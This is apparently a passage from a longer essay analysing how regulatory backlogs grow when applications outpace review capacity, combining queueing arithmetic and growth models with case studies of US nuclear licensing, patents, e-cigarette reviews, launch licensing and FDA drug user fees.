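Putting this into the earlier formula for a changing delay, g × (1 − dT/dt), gives a growth rate of h again.

If applications double every year (g = 0.693) and capacity grows 5% a year (h = 0.049), the wait lengthens by 0.93 years every year. In twelve months the regulator gets through about 26 days' worth of applications. The table follows this case from year 0. (Its figures, like the others in this section unless a source is named, are arithmetic from the assumptions and not forecasts.)

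| Year | Applications a year | Approvals a year | Backlog | Wait of products approved now | Wait ahead of a new application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 110 | 223 | 0.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 | 3,200 | 128 | 3,906 | 2.7 years | 19 years |
| 10 | 102,400 | 163 | 146,000 | 6.7 years | 78 years |

The wait grows more slowly at first because the regulator is still working through the few applications from the early years. By year 10 it is growing by 0.84 years per year, and this rate then rises slowly towards 0.93.

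The last two columns differ so much because approval times describe only the applications that have reached a decision. A company that applies in year 5 would see products coming out after a wait of 2.7 years but would wait 19 years for its own. In practice, most companies would give up long before the wait reached 78 years, which would shorten the queue without adding any approvals.

A fixed delay of five years would have let 3,200 products through in year 10, compared with 163 here.

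At ordinary growth rates, the same problem can go unnoticed for a long time. If applications grow 5% a year and capacity grows 3%, the wait after ten years is a little over nine months, but in the long run it lengthens by almost five months a year.

### Capacity that follows with a lag

Capacity may instead grow as fast as applications but lag behind them, because a legislature has to approve funding and the agency has to hire and train staff. Suppose this takes k years, so that capacity today equals the rate at which applications arrived k years ago. The regulator then has just enough staff to decide the applications that arrived k years ago, and the wait settles at k years. Approvals grow at g again, and the lag acts as a fixed delay that affects only their level.

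If applications double every year and capacity follows three years behind, the regulator can decide at most an eighth as many applications as arrive each year. Yet nobody waits more than three years, because only an eighth as many applications arrived three years ago. In general, if capacity is always a fraction f of current applications, the wait is ln(1/f)/g, where g is the continuous growth rate of applications. A regulator with capacity for half of current applications would run one year behind if applications doubled every year, and 14 years behind if they grew 5% a year.

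The next table compares this regulator with the one whose capacity grows 5% a year. Both start with capacity for 100 applications a year, and both received a steady 100 a year before year 0.

| Year | Backlog, capacity growing 5% | Backlog, capacity three years behind | Wait of products approved, capacity growing 5% | Wait of products approved, capacity three years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 687 | 710 | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
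| 5 | 3,906 | 3,740 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 146,000 | 129,000 | 6.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 151 million | 132 million | 15.4 years | 3.0 years |

The backlogs are never far apart, though by year 10 the regulator that follows with a lag approves almost 80 times as many products a year as the regulator whose capacity grows 5% a year. A backlog that doubles every year therefore doesn't mean that growth is capped. The wait eventually distinguishes the two cases, because it levels off under the regulator that follows with a lag and keeps lengthening under the other. In year 3, however, the regulator with 5% growth looks slightly better, since the other has not yet received any new staff.

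Following at this speed would be hard because, if the number of reviewers doubled every year, half of them would always have been in the job for less than a year. A regulator that trusted a forecast could hire ahead of the applications and reduce k, but it would pay for idle staff if the applications did not come.

### Backlog, wait and load

The usual way to get from a backlog to a wait is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of items in a system (L) equals the average rate at which they arrive (λ) times the average time each one spends there (W):

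L = λ × W

If 100 applications arrive each year and the regulator has 300 on its books on average, each spends three years there.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof for a system that starts and ends a period empty, such as a supermarket over one day. The proof uses the total time that all customers spend in the shop. Dividing this total by the length of the day gives the average number of customers inside, and dividing it by the number of customers gives the average length of a visit. The first average divided by the second is the number of customers per hour. The law works because a customer in a queue adds to the count and to the waiting time at the same moment.

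The proof holds for any order of service, even if the arrival rate varies during the day. So if every review takes the same amount of work, changing the order affects which applications wait but not the average wait.

Little extends the proof to systems that are never empty, but the average wait then covers only time spent inside the period, which is a serious limitation for a fast-growing queue. Over the first ten years of the example, the average application spends 1.4 years waiting if capacity grows 5% a year and 1.2 years if capacity follows three years behind. These averages are low and close together because most of the applications have only just arrived. The products approved in year 10 had waited 6.7 and 3.0 years, respectively. Little points out that the exact law measures what has happened and does not forecast. Detecting a cap would require following applications from the same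 year until they were decided.

Applications can wait even when the regulator has enough capacity overall, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. Reviewers cannot save idle time from a quiet month for a busy one.

In the simplest model, one team reviews applications one at a time. They arrive at random, and review times vary so much that the time already spent on a review says nothing about when it will end. Let the load, ρ, be the share of the time that the team is busy. Over a long period, the number of applications in the system rises from any level to the next as often as it falls back. This makes each number ρ times as likely as the number below it, which gives an average of ρ/(1 − ρ). A new application has to wait for all of those to finish, so its average wait before review begins is

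Wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time

The formula gives the middle column of this table. The last column is for ten such teams sharing one queue.

| Load | Average wait, one team | Average wait, ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 review time | 0.01 review times |
| 80% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.6 |

Waits rise steeply near full load because a team can clear a queue that builds up by chance only in time that would otherwise be idle. Raising the load from 80% to 95% cuts idle time to a quarter of what it was and makes the wait almost five times as long. A regulator needs idle time to decide applications quickly, even though an auditor might see a team that is idle for a fifth of its time as wasteful. Larger regulators need less idle time, because one team can take the next application while another is stuck on a difficult one.

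These are averages for a steady load, and growth soon uses up the spare capacity. A regulator at 80% load reaches full load in four and a half years if applications grow 5% a year, and in less than four months if they double every year. After that, the trend in applications matters far more than chance.

### What a one-off increase in capacity buys

The same calculation applies to any one-off multiplier, whether it comes from a large hiring round, a simpler form or a tool that lets each reviewer do more. Suppose a regulator is at its limit and multiplies its capacity by m, with no growth afterwards. Applications catch up when e^(gt) = m, so the increase lasts

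ln(m)/g years

| Capacity multiplied by | Applications growing 5% a year | Growing 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 years | 2.6 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 47 years | 8.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 94 years | 18 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 142 years | 26 years | 10 years |

A tenfold increase in review capacity would be enough for two generations at the slowest of these growth rates, but for only 3.3 years at the fastest. If capacity also grew 5% a year, the increase would last 3.6 years at the fastest rate.

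The increase still helps after the queue returns. If capacity keeps growing at h, the regulator approves ten times as many products every year as it otherwise would, and in the long run the products it approves have waited 3.3 years less. This is a large level effect, but the wait again lengthens by 1 − h/g years each year, and approvals again grow at h.

Only repeated increases in review capacity affect the rate. A regulator that increased its capacity tenfold every 3.3 years would keep up with applications that double yearly, since its capacity would also be doubling yearly.

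### Few approvals, each worth more

A cap on the number of approvals does not have to cap growth, because some products are worth far more than others. The value that a year's approvals add is their number times their average value, and the continuous growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts:

Growth in approved value = growth in approvals + growth in value per approval

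If approvals grow 5% a year and the average approved product is worth 25% more each year, approved value grows 31% a year.

How long this can continue depends on whether new products replace old ones or add to them. If a manufacturer designs a better engine every month but the regulator can review only one a year, the manufacturer can submit its latest design each year. The engines on sale then improve as fast as the designs do, with at most about a year of extra delay, and airlines lose little by missing the other eleven designs. But if a drug company finds twelve drugs for twelve different diseases and the regulator can review only one, patients with the other eleven diseases get no new drug.

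*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) compares two answers to a similar question about how many valuable ideas growth needs. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, each new idea has a random productivity, and producers use only the best one found so far. After K ideas, the chance that the next one beats the best is about 1/K. If K grows at a constant rate, researchers try more ideas every year, but each is less likely to succeed. These effects cancel, so the number of improvements per year stays constant.

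In Kortum's model productivity still grows exponentially, because he assumes that the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution. Extremely good ideas are then rare, but common enough for each new best idea to beat the last by the same proportion on average. Jones gives the example of 40,000 valuable new ideas in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which would be enough for constant exponential growth. A regulator that had to review only the improvements could then keep up indefinitely with the same staff.

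Jones's own model draws ideas from distributions such as the normal, where extremely good ideas are much rarer. Researchers compensate by combining ingredients, since N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. If N grows exponentially, so does productivity. But each improvement is small, so growth requires an exponentially rising number of them. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all increased substantially over time, which Jones takes as support for his model.

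If he is right, a cap on the number of improvements would eventually hold growth down. A cap on approvals may not, because one application can contain many improvements. An airliner, for example, uses many patents but needs only one type certificate. Rising patent counts therefore show that growth has come with more ideas, but not whether it needs more approvals.

Putting more into each application slows approvals if the regulator then needs more time to review it. If the hours needed per application grow at a rate r and the regulator's total hours grow at h, approvals can grow no faster than h − r. Larger applications are then a net gain only if value per approval grows faster than r. Reviewing the most valuable applications first would also raise the average value per approval, but adding the growth rates of approvals and value per approval is a poor guide if the economy depends on a few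 weak links that are still awaiting approval.

### Weitzman's limit on processing ideas

The best-known model of growth with too many ideas and too little capacity to deal with them is economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998). It likens invention to plant breeding, where a research station crosses existing varieties to get new ones, and each success becomes material for further crosses. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by how many potential ideas people can turn into usable form, and much less by how many they can think of.

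The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with made-up numbers. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, researchers gain 49 new ideas, and the 149 they now have form 6,076 untried pairs. After a few more rounds there are 1.6 million untried pairs, and one round later there are 153 million. If testing a pair costs $1 million, all US output in 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests a year. In that last round, money for testing replaces the supply of ideas as the limit on progress.

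Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write the model out. Let H be the number of new combinations in a year, Y the economy's output and *s* the share of output that goes into processing them. Spending per combination is *s*Y/H, and the chance that a combination becomes a useful idea, π, rises with that spending. So

New useful ideas a year = H × π(*s*Y/H)

As combinations multiply, the spending on each one shrinks towards zero. For very small amounts the chance of success is proportional to the spending, say *p* × *s*Y/H, and H cancels:

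New useful ideas a year = *p* × *s*Y

The number of combinations no longer matters. Output depends on useful ideas and capital, and the economy pays for both out of output, so all three eventually grow exponentially at the same rate.

The regulator's queue works the same way up to a point. Once applications exceed capacity, further applications do not lead to further approvals, and growth depends on how fast capacity grows. In the model, when the number of useful ideas grows at a steady rate, the number of new pairs of them grows twice as fast. If researchers had to test the pairs in order at a constant cost each, the wait for testing would lengthen by six months every year, according to the formula 1 − h/g, even while the economy grew steadily.

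But Weitzman assumes that a constant share of output pays for processing, so processing capacity grows as fast as the economy and h equals the growth rate of output. In his model, a higher share raises the growth rate permanently. A real regulator's budget does not rise automatically with output, so its h depends on whoever sets that budget. If the budget buys the same number of reviews every year while the economy grows, approvals stay constant, and their contribution to growth shrinks toward zero unless the value per approval rises.

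Tsur and Zemel asked what share of output a society should spend on processing to get the most from its output over time. In their version, a tax on households pays for the processing. They found that the best share varies widely early on, from nothing to all of output, but becomes constant in an economy that keeps growing, so the best processing budget grows in proportion to output in the long run. This gives some support for tying a regulator's budget to the size of the economy, but only to the extent that its reviews resemble the research in the model.

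The resemblance is limited. Processing in the model means finding out whether an idea works at all, as Edison did when he tried thousands of materials for his light bulb filament. Companies do most of that work before they apply. The model also lets researchers spend less and less on each combination and accept a lower chance of success. A regulator that did the same with applications would make worse decisions, and if it kept its standards, it would have a queue instead.

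The number of applications that reach the regulator depends on how well companies sort their own ideas. In Jones's model, the number of possible recipes can explode because, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, researchers sort through them at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. Progress would slow if every recipe cost something to examine. Two of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought AI systems would find it fairly easy to produce many ideas for AI research and harder to tell the good ones from the bad. If these two are right and the same holds for products, companies could soon have far more candidates than they can judge, and part of the sorting might fall to regulators.

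Weitzman also considered how growth changes if the cost of processing ideas changes as they accumulate. According to the essay, growth can stop if combining ideas keeps getting harder, and can become infinite if it keeps getting easier. For a regulator, the equivalent of this cost is the hours each application takes. Cutting those hours once multiplies capacity only once, but if they fell by the same percentage every year, capacity would keep growing without more staff.

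## What happened when applications surged

The regulator in these calculations hires at a steady rate, spends the same time on every application and lets the queue grow, but real agencies have other options. Since the 1960s, US regulators of nuclear reactors, e-cigarettes and rocket launches have each faced a surge of work, and the US patent office has built up comparable backlogs.

### Nuclear reactors, 1965–1970

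In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, cheap enough to beat coal. Westinghouse made similar offers, and US utilities began ordering reactors much faster than expected. Montgomery and Quirk (1978) counted 7 orders in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967 in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*. Each reactor needed a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, and later an operating licence.

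According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload rose by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average time to process a construction permit went from about one year to more than 18 months.

The AEC did try to hire more reviewers. A longer NRC history of the period reports that the division reviewing applications had 32 engineers in 1964 and more than twice as many by the end of 1967. Then Presidents Johnson and Nixon capped federal hiring, and the regulatory staff almost stopped growing. In 1969 the AEC's chairman asked Nixon in person for money to hire more regulators, with little success.

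A sevenfold rise over five years is a continuous growth rate (g) of 39% a year, and a 50% rise is 8% a year (h). By the formula 1 − h/g, the wait should have lengthened by 0.79 years each year, or about four years by 1970, but it lengthened by somewhat more than six months.

Part of the gap comes from the formula, which describes a queue that has already been growing for many years. The exact equation, starting with no backlog in 1965, gives an extra wait of only 1.9 years for applications decided in 1970. (A company that applied in 1970 would have had five years ahead of it.)

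The caseload figure explains much of the rest, because it seems to measure pending work, which can grow much faster than the number of new applications. The table combines order and year-end figures from Montgomery and Quirk with permit data from the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Construction permits issued | Waiting for a construction permit at year end | Under review for an operating licence at year end |
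|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1966 | 21 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 1967 | 31 | 14 | 26 | 4 |
| 1968 | 16 | 23 | 15 | 13 |
| 1969 | 8 | 7 | 19 | 17 |
| 1970 | 15 | 10 | 27 | 26 |

The number of reactors under review at either stage rose from 7 to 53, an increase of about 660%, close to the quoted 600%. New applications rose less and then fell back. If few companies withdrew, adding each year's permits to the change in the number waiting gives about 4 applications in 1965, 25 in 1967 and 11 in 1969. The AEC could therefore catch up a little in 1968, when it issued 23 permits and the number waiting fell by 11.

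It also issued far more permits than one would expect from the size of its staff. If four applications a year had kept it fully occupied in 1965, and its output had then grown in line with its staff, it would have issued about 26 permits over the next five years, but it issued 59. The division that reviewed applications grew faster than the regulatory staff as a whole, at least until 1968. Some permits were also for pairs of reactors, such as the twin units the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered for Browns Ferry in 1966, and reviewing a pair presumably took less than twice the work of reviewing a single reactor.

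Licensing in two steps also let the AEC put off some of its review work. For a construction permit, a utility had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, but did not have to supply complete designs for the safety systems. Reviewers could settle the remaining questions during construction. By the end of 1970, 26 reactors were under review for an operating licence, compared with 3 five years earlier. Part of the queue had moved to this later stage, where it did not count towards construction permit times.

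At least one of the questions left open was serious. The new reactors were large enough that a melted core might break through the containment building, so safety depended on the emergency cooling system. In small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency coolant flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests were a poor guide to a real plant. But they cast doubt on the AEC's methods for predicting such an accident. By then, the AEC had already allowed construction of dozens of large reactors.

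Queueing explains only part of the extra six months. Designs had jumped to 1,000 megawatts when utilities had run only units of 200 megawatts or less, and opponents were contesting more permits. In 1967 the head of reactor licensing said his staff could grant an uncontested permit within seven months if they ever received a "perfect application", but they had never received one.

The wait kept growing despite simpler procedures. In 1965 a panel drawn mostly from the nuclear industry urged the AEC to cut the time for a permit to about six months, and the AEC moved quickly to adopt many of its proposals. The panel also wanted to end the requirement that an outside advisory committee review every application. Congress was still considering that change fourteen years later, when Ehrlich (1979), in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, estimated that it would save two or three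 months.

By then a construction permit took 30 months on average, even though new orders had collapsed in 1975, so the AEC's growing workload cannot explain this later increase. Montgomery and Quirk point to the environmental and antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards introduced after 1970. Ehrlich, writing for the Congressional Budget Office, found that regulatory reform would not affect about two-thirds of the delay in licensing and building reactors. The longest delays came from weak demand for electricity and from utilities' trouble raising money.

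Even in the 1960s, faster permits might not have brought reactors into use much sooner. *Nuclear regulation*, an article from the California Institute of Technology, finds that until about 1972, bottlenecks in the industries supplying the plants were as bad as those in licensing. If the AEC had issued permits twice as fast, some projects might have ended up waiting for manufacturers instead.

The slow reviews may have had some benefit. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of US plants, found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1% longer to review had, on average, 0.4% fewer reportable safety events a month. The association is substantial, but review time includes time when nobody is working on the application. More hours of scrutiny could plausibly make a reactor safer, but a longer wait for a free reviewer probably would not.

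The NRC later had the opposite problem. In the 2000s it expected a surge of new reactor applications, and Congress raised its budget by two-thirds to prepare, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). The surge did not come, and the agency had to shrink again. After that experience, legislators may be reluctant to fund reviewers before applications arrive, which would lengthen the lag between a surge and the capacity to review it.

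### Patents

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop other people from making or selling the invention. A company can sell its own product while its patent application is pending, so a patent backlog does not hold back products the way a queue for type certificates does. But examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) also have too many applications and too few hours, and the office has much better data than most regulators.

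The backlog peaked around 2009 and fell after the USPTO hired more examiners. In 2020, 576,103 applications were waiting for a first examination, according to the office's *2025 Agency Financial Report*. By January 2025 the number had risen 45% to a record 837,928.

Little of the backlog's growth came from a surge in applications. The office received about 475,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, only 2% more than the year before, according to its director's testimony to Congress, Squires (2026). The backlog had been growing by roughly 60,000 a year. If filings were near their 2025 level throughout, the office was processing about seven applications for every eight it received. Four years of that shortfall were enough to produce the largest backlog in the office's history.

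The office has since started to catch up. By 6 April 2026 the backlog had fallen to 776,995, and examiners had issued more first decisions since October than the office had received new applications, which had not happened within a fiscal year for nearly a decade (USPTO, 2026). The backlog target for the end of September was about 688,000. The office was also close to its goal of having almost no applications wait more than 36 months (Zuhn, 2026).

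The average wait for a first decision still rose from 20.5 months in January 2025 to 22.2 months in February 2026. It may have risen because examiners were clearing old applications, since the average covers only applications they have just reached. With the backlog at its April level, an office that kept pace with filings would take about 20 months to reach a new application. Recent approval times can overstate the wait ahead when a queue is shrinking and understate it when the queue is growing.

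An office can also get through more applications by giving examiners less time for each. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, according to the law professors Frakes and Wasserman. They studied whether more time would change examiners' decisions. Comparing quick and slow examiners would not answer this, since some examiners are more lenient and some fields are harder. But the patent office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the government pay grades. Each promotion cuts the time allowed by about 10% to 15%, as Wasserman told the Senate, and examiners at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom.

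Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, compared individual examiners before and after these promotions, so fixed differences in strictness between examiners could not explain the results. Promoted examiners also have more experience, which might make them more willing to grant patents. To separate this effect from that of promotion, they also looked at how grant rates changed with years of experience within a single grade.

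When a promotion left examiners less time per application, they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling every examiner's time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That estimate is an extrapolation, and a promotion may bring other changes, such as lighter supervision. But the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, because the same examiners granted more applications when they had less time.

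A surge in applications could affect product approval differently from patents. US law presumes that a patent application is valid unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it, so an examiner who runs out of time tends to grant it. Most product regulators put the burden of proof on the applicant, so a reviewer who runs out of time can refuse the application or ask for more evidence without showing that anything is wrong with the product.

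### E-cigarettes, 2020

The FDA faced a surge of this kind with e-cigarettes. In 2016, when many e-cigarettes were already on sale, it extended its tobacco rules to cover them. A federal court later ordered manufacturers to apply for approval by 9 September 2020. Products whose applications were submitted by that date could stay on the market for up to a year while the FDA reviewed them.

The agency had little experience with such reviews. By the end of September 2020, it had approved only 14 tobacco products through this route and denied 6, according to the FDA's *Actions on Tobacco Product Marketing Applications From CY 2013 to FY 2020*. It had received 233 applications that fiscal year by late July (UCSF, 2020). Companies had registered more than 400 million products under the new rules, and the FDA warned before the deadline that it was unlikely to finish reviewing the applications within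 a year.

The FDA had received applications for more than 6.5 million products by the deadline, its acting commissioner and the head of its tobacco centre reported a year later (Woodcock and Zeller, 2021). There were fewer separate decisions to make than this figure suggests, because one company put more than 4 million products into a single submission. By mid-January 2021, the FDA had done the initial processing for 4.8 million products from just over 230 companies. Some applications were still very large, with up to two million files in one application.

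No agency could have hired enough people in a year to examine each product in detail. The FDA first checked whether applications were complete, and refused to review many that lacked lists of ingredients, labels for each product or an adequate environmental assessment. In August 2021 it sent one company a single letter refusing to review applications for about 4.5 million products, because it said their environmental assessments were inadequate. Those products were more than two-thirds of all those submitted by the deadline.

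The FDA then turned to the applications that had passed these checks. On 26 August it issued its first denials for e-cigarettes, and within two weeks it had denied more than 946,000 flavoured products. Within a year of the deadline, it had acted on about 93% of the applications submitted on time.

Applications kept coming, including ones for more than 18 million products after the deadline. By March 2023 the agency had decided on more than 99% of nearly 26 million products and had authorised 23 new e-cigarette products and devices (FDA, 2023). It had gone from making a few hundred decisions a year to making millions, but approvals had hardly increased. Growth depends on approvals, so counting decisions would be a very misleading way to measure how well a regulator was keeping up.

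Some of these products would have failed however many reviewers the FDA had, and a strict agency with plenty of time might have authorised very few. But a refusal over a missing document doesn't show whether the product would have met the standard. The company has to apply again to find out, which adds to the FDA's work the next year.

Bulk refusals also led to lawsuits. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, makers of flavoured e-liquids argued that the FDA had changed the evidence it wanted after they had applied. They also complained that it had told companies their marketing plans would be important, then had not evaluated them in order to save time. An appeals court sided with the companies in January 2024. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside and rejected the claim that the FDA had unfairly changed its requirements, but sent the case back for the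 lower court to reconsider whether evaluating the marketing plans would have made any difference. The FDA had cleared its own queue quickly, but litigation left the companies without a final answer more than three and a half years after the denials.

### Rocket launches

Commercial spaceflight comes closest to the steady exponential growth in the earlier calculations. FAA-licensed launches and reentries rose from 14 in the 2015 fiscal year to 148 in 2024, according to SpaceDaily's *New milestone for FAA licensed commercial space operations as regulatory update begins*. That is growth of 30% a year. In 2025 there were more than 200, Jack Daleo reports in *FLYING* magazine.

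The office that licenses them has not grown to match. According to the FAA's 2027 budget proposal, demand rose 52.7% after fiscal year 2023 while staffing stayed the same. The office's funding fell 5.6% in 2026, to $39.6 million, according to ISS Tracker's *FAA to begin collecting user fees for commercial launches and reentries*. For 2027 the FAA requested $56.8 million and an increase from 136 positions to 206. If the workload grew in proportion to operations, the 70 added positions would cover about 19 months of growth at 30% a year.

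Despite this, the FAA has decided on new licences within the legal limit of 180 days 98% of the time. The 180 days start only when the agency accepts an application, so time spent preparing an acceptable one does not count. But the FAA could keep up mainly because most launches do not need a new licence. In 2024 it took 49 licensing actions for 148 operations: two new licences, 10 renewals and 37 modifications.

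In 2020 the FAA took this further by replacing several sets of regulations with a single set, known as Part 450, for all types of space vehicle (Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*). One licence can now cover different versions of a vehicle, different missions and several launch sites, which makes it more like a type certificate. The old and new rules ran side by side for five years, and since March 2026 all operators have had to use the new ones (FAA).

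The change took a lot of work. By late 2024 the FAA had issued only seven licences under Part 450, and companies and members of Congress complained that its reviews were slow. That November, it set up a committee to revise the rule (FAA, 2024), only about three and a half years after operators could first use it. Other critics, according to Daleo, worry that the agency has become too permissive. Broader licences reduce the number of decisions, but each decision covers more possible flights and can be harder to make.

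Some work also still grows with the number of launches. The FAA carried out 810 inspections in 2024, more than five for every operation. Under a policy President Trump announced in August 2026, the government expects to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030 and potentially 10,000 launches by 2035 (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026). Reaching those levels from about 200 in 2025 would require growth of 38% a year until 2030 and 58% a year after that. If the FAA kept carrying out as many inspections per operation as in 2024, it would need more than 50,000 in 2035.

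### Four responses

Agencies can respond to a surge by letting applicants wait longer, hiring more staff, spending less time on each case, or refusing applications in bulk. Most combine these responses. The AEC hired engineers until 1968 and let the wait lengthen throughout. The two-step process also allowed it to spend less time on each construction permit.

When the other responses fall short, waits grow without anyone deciding that they should. Longer waits leave the quality of review intact, but applicants will wait only so long. Hiring is the only one of the four responses that could match growth indefinitely without changing how the agency reviews each case, but it depends on whoever controls the budget. In both the reactor and launch cases, the government held down staff or funding while the workload was rising. Fees from applicants can help fund hiring, as they did with the FDA's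 backlog of generic drugs.

Spending less time per case gives a one-time increase in output, and the patent evidence suggests that it also changes decisions. Much depends on which work the agency drops. When one launch licence covers fifty flights, the FAA spends much less review time per flight and can still examine the licence carefully, but a patent examiner with half the usual hours has to search less. Refusing applications in bulk can clear almost any backlog, but it puts no more products on the market.

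None of these surges was a sustained yearly doubling. Reactor orders tripled in 1966, rose by about half in 1967, and then fell by half in each of the next two years. E-cigarette applications arrived mostly in a few large batches because legal deadlines prompted them. Patent filings barely grew. Launches grew exponentially for a decade, but at 30% a year. The FAA coped largely because the same companies were repeating similar flights.

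These cases are therefore better evidence of how agencies behave at the start of a surge than of what they could do if it continued. The AEC got some relief when orders fell, but it would have had none if orders had doubled steadily. On the other hand, no government has had to decide how much to spend on review when the products waiting for approval could double the size of the economy in a few years.

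| Surge | Growth in applications or workload | Staff or budget | Waiting time | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, 1965–1970 | Caseload up about 600%; orders rose from 7 to 31 a year by 1967, then fell | Staff up about 50% | Construction permits went from about 1 year to over 18 months | Applicants waited longer, and some safety questions moved to the operating licence |
| Patents, 2020–2026 | Filings up 2% in 2025; backlog up 45% between 2020 and January 2025 | Output about one-eighth below filings until 2025 | First decisions went from 20.5 months to 22.2 between January 2025 and February 2026 | Applicants waited longer; examiners with less time per case granted more patents |
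| E-cigarettes, 2020–2021 | From a few hundred applications a year to over 6.5 million products at one deadline | Could not grow on this scale | FDA acted on 93% within a year, while products stayed on sale | The FDA refused most products in bulk |
| Launches, 2015–2026 | Operations up from 14 to over 200 a year by 2025 | Staff unchanged after 2023; 51% more positions proposed for 2027 | FAA met its 180-day limit 98% of the time | The FAA let one licence cover many launches |

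## Whether fees let regulators hire as applications grow

Governments were slow to pay for more reviewers when reactor orders rose in the 1960s and when rocket launches multiplied in the 2020s. Fees can avoid this problem because a regulator's income can grow with its workload if companies pay for the review of their own products. US drug companies have paid user fees since 1992, and companies that apply to the NRC pay for its reviews by the hour. The FAA charges aircraft makers nothing for a type certificate and relies on money from Congress.

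### From a fee to a trained reviewer

The FDA charges fees for new drugs under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which Congress renews every five years. Each year, the agency calculates a target for total revenue and sets fees to reach it. About a fifth of the revenue comes from application fees and the rest from yearly fees on drugs already approved. For a given target, the FDA charges less per application when it expects more of them, so revenue grows only if the target does.

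A workload adjustment can raise the fee revenue target. The FDA forecasts how many applications and other requests it will receive in the coming year, estimates how much staff time they will take, and adds the cost of the extra staff it thinks it can realistically hire. In principle, this formula would let revenue follow very fast growth with a short lag, which would act as a fixed delay. But a forecast based on past trends would be too low at the start of a surge, and revenue would stop keeping up if the FDA couldn't find enough recruits.

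A small company's first application is usually exempt from fees, as are applications for most rare-disease drugs, so a surge led by start-ups would increase the regulator's workload more than its fee income.

Congress then has to let the FDA collect the fees and spend them. The agency's authority to collect them expires in September 2027 unless Congress passes a new law, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. Spending them requires a yearly appropriation, which is often late. In August 2026 a Senate committee had not yet advanced any spending bill for the fiscal year starting in October, and the two chambers were considering different stopgaps, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Action On FDA Bills Ahead Of August Recess* (2026) reports. During the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, the FDA could not accept new drug applications that required a fee because it had no authority to collect the money,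 even though companies were willing to pay.

Even when the FDA can spend the money, it has to find people to hire. In negotiations over the next fee agreement, drug companies wanted funding to reflect the FDA's "realistic ability to hire staff" (Gingery 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). Governments can also choose to employ fewer staff than the fees would pay for. Thousands of FDA staff lost their jobs in 2025, according to MedTech Dive.

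A new reviewer then has to learn the job, often from experienced colleagues who have applications of their own to finish. If many people leave, the agency can spend a lot on recruitment and training without adding capacity. American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) names staff turnover as the main risk to carrying out the next agreement.

### New drugs since 1992

When Congress passed PDUFA, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives averages of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. A few very slow cases can raise an average well above the median, so the averages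 and medians are not strictly comparable, but both sets of figures show a large improvement.

The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fees. More staff probably did account for much of the change. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). Each additional hundred staff must have saved less time as the centre grew, because at the earlier estimate of 3.3 months per hundred, the whole increase would have saved almost 45 months, which is longer than the average review took in 1991.

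The FDA achieved this with a fairly modest workload of 100 to 150 new drug applications a year, according to Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020). Between 1981 and 2005 the drug centre's staff grew by about 3.5% a year, fast enough to double in 20 years. The history of PDUFA is good evidence that fees can shorten a queue, but PDUFA has never been tested against exponential growth in applications.

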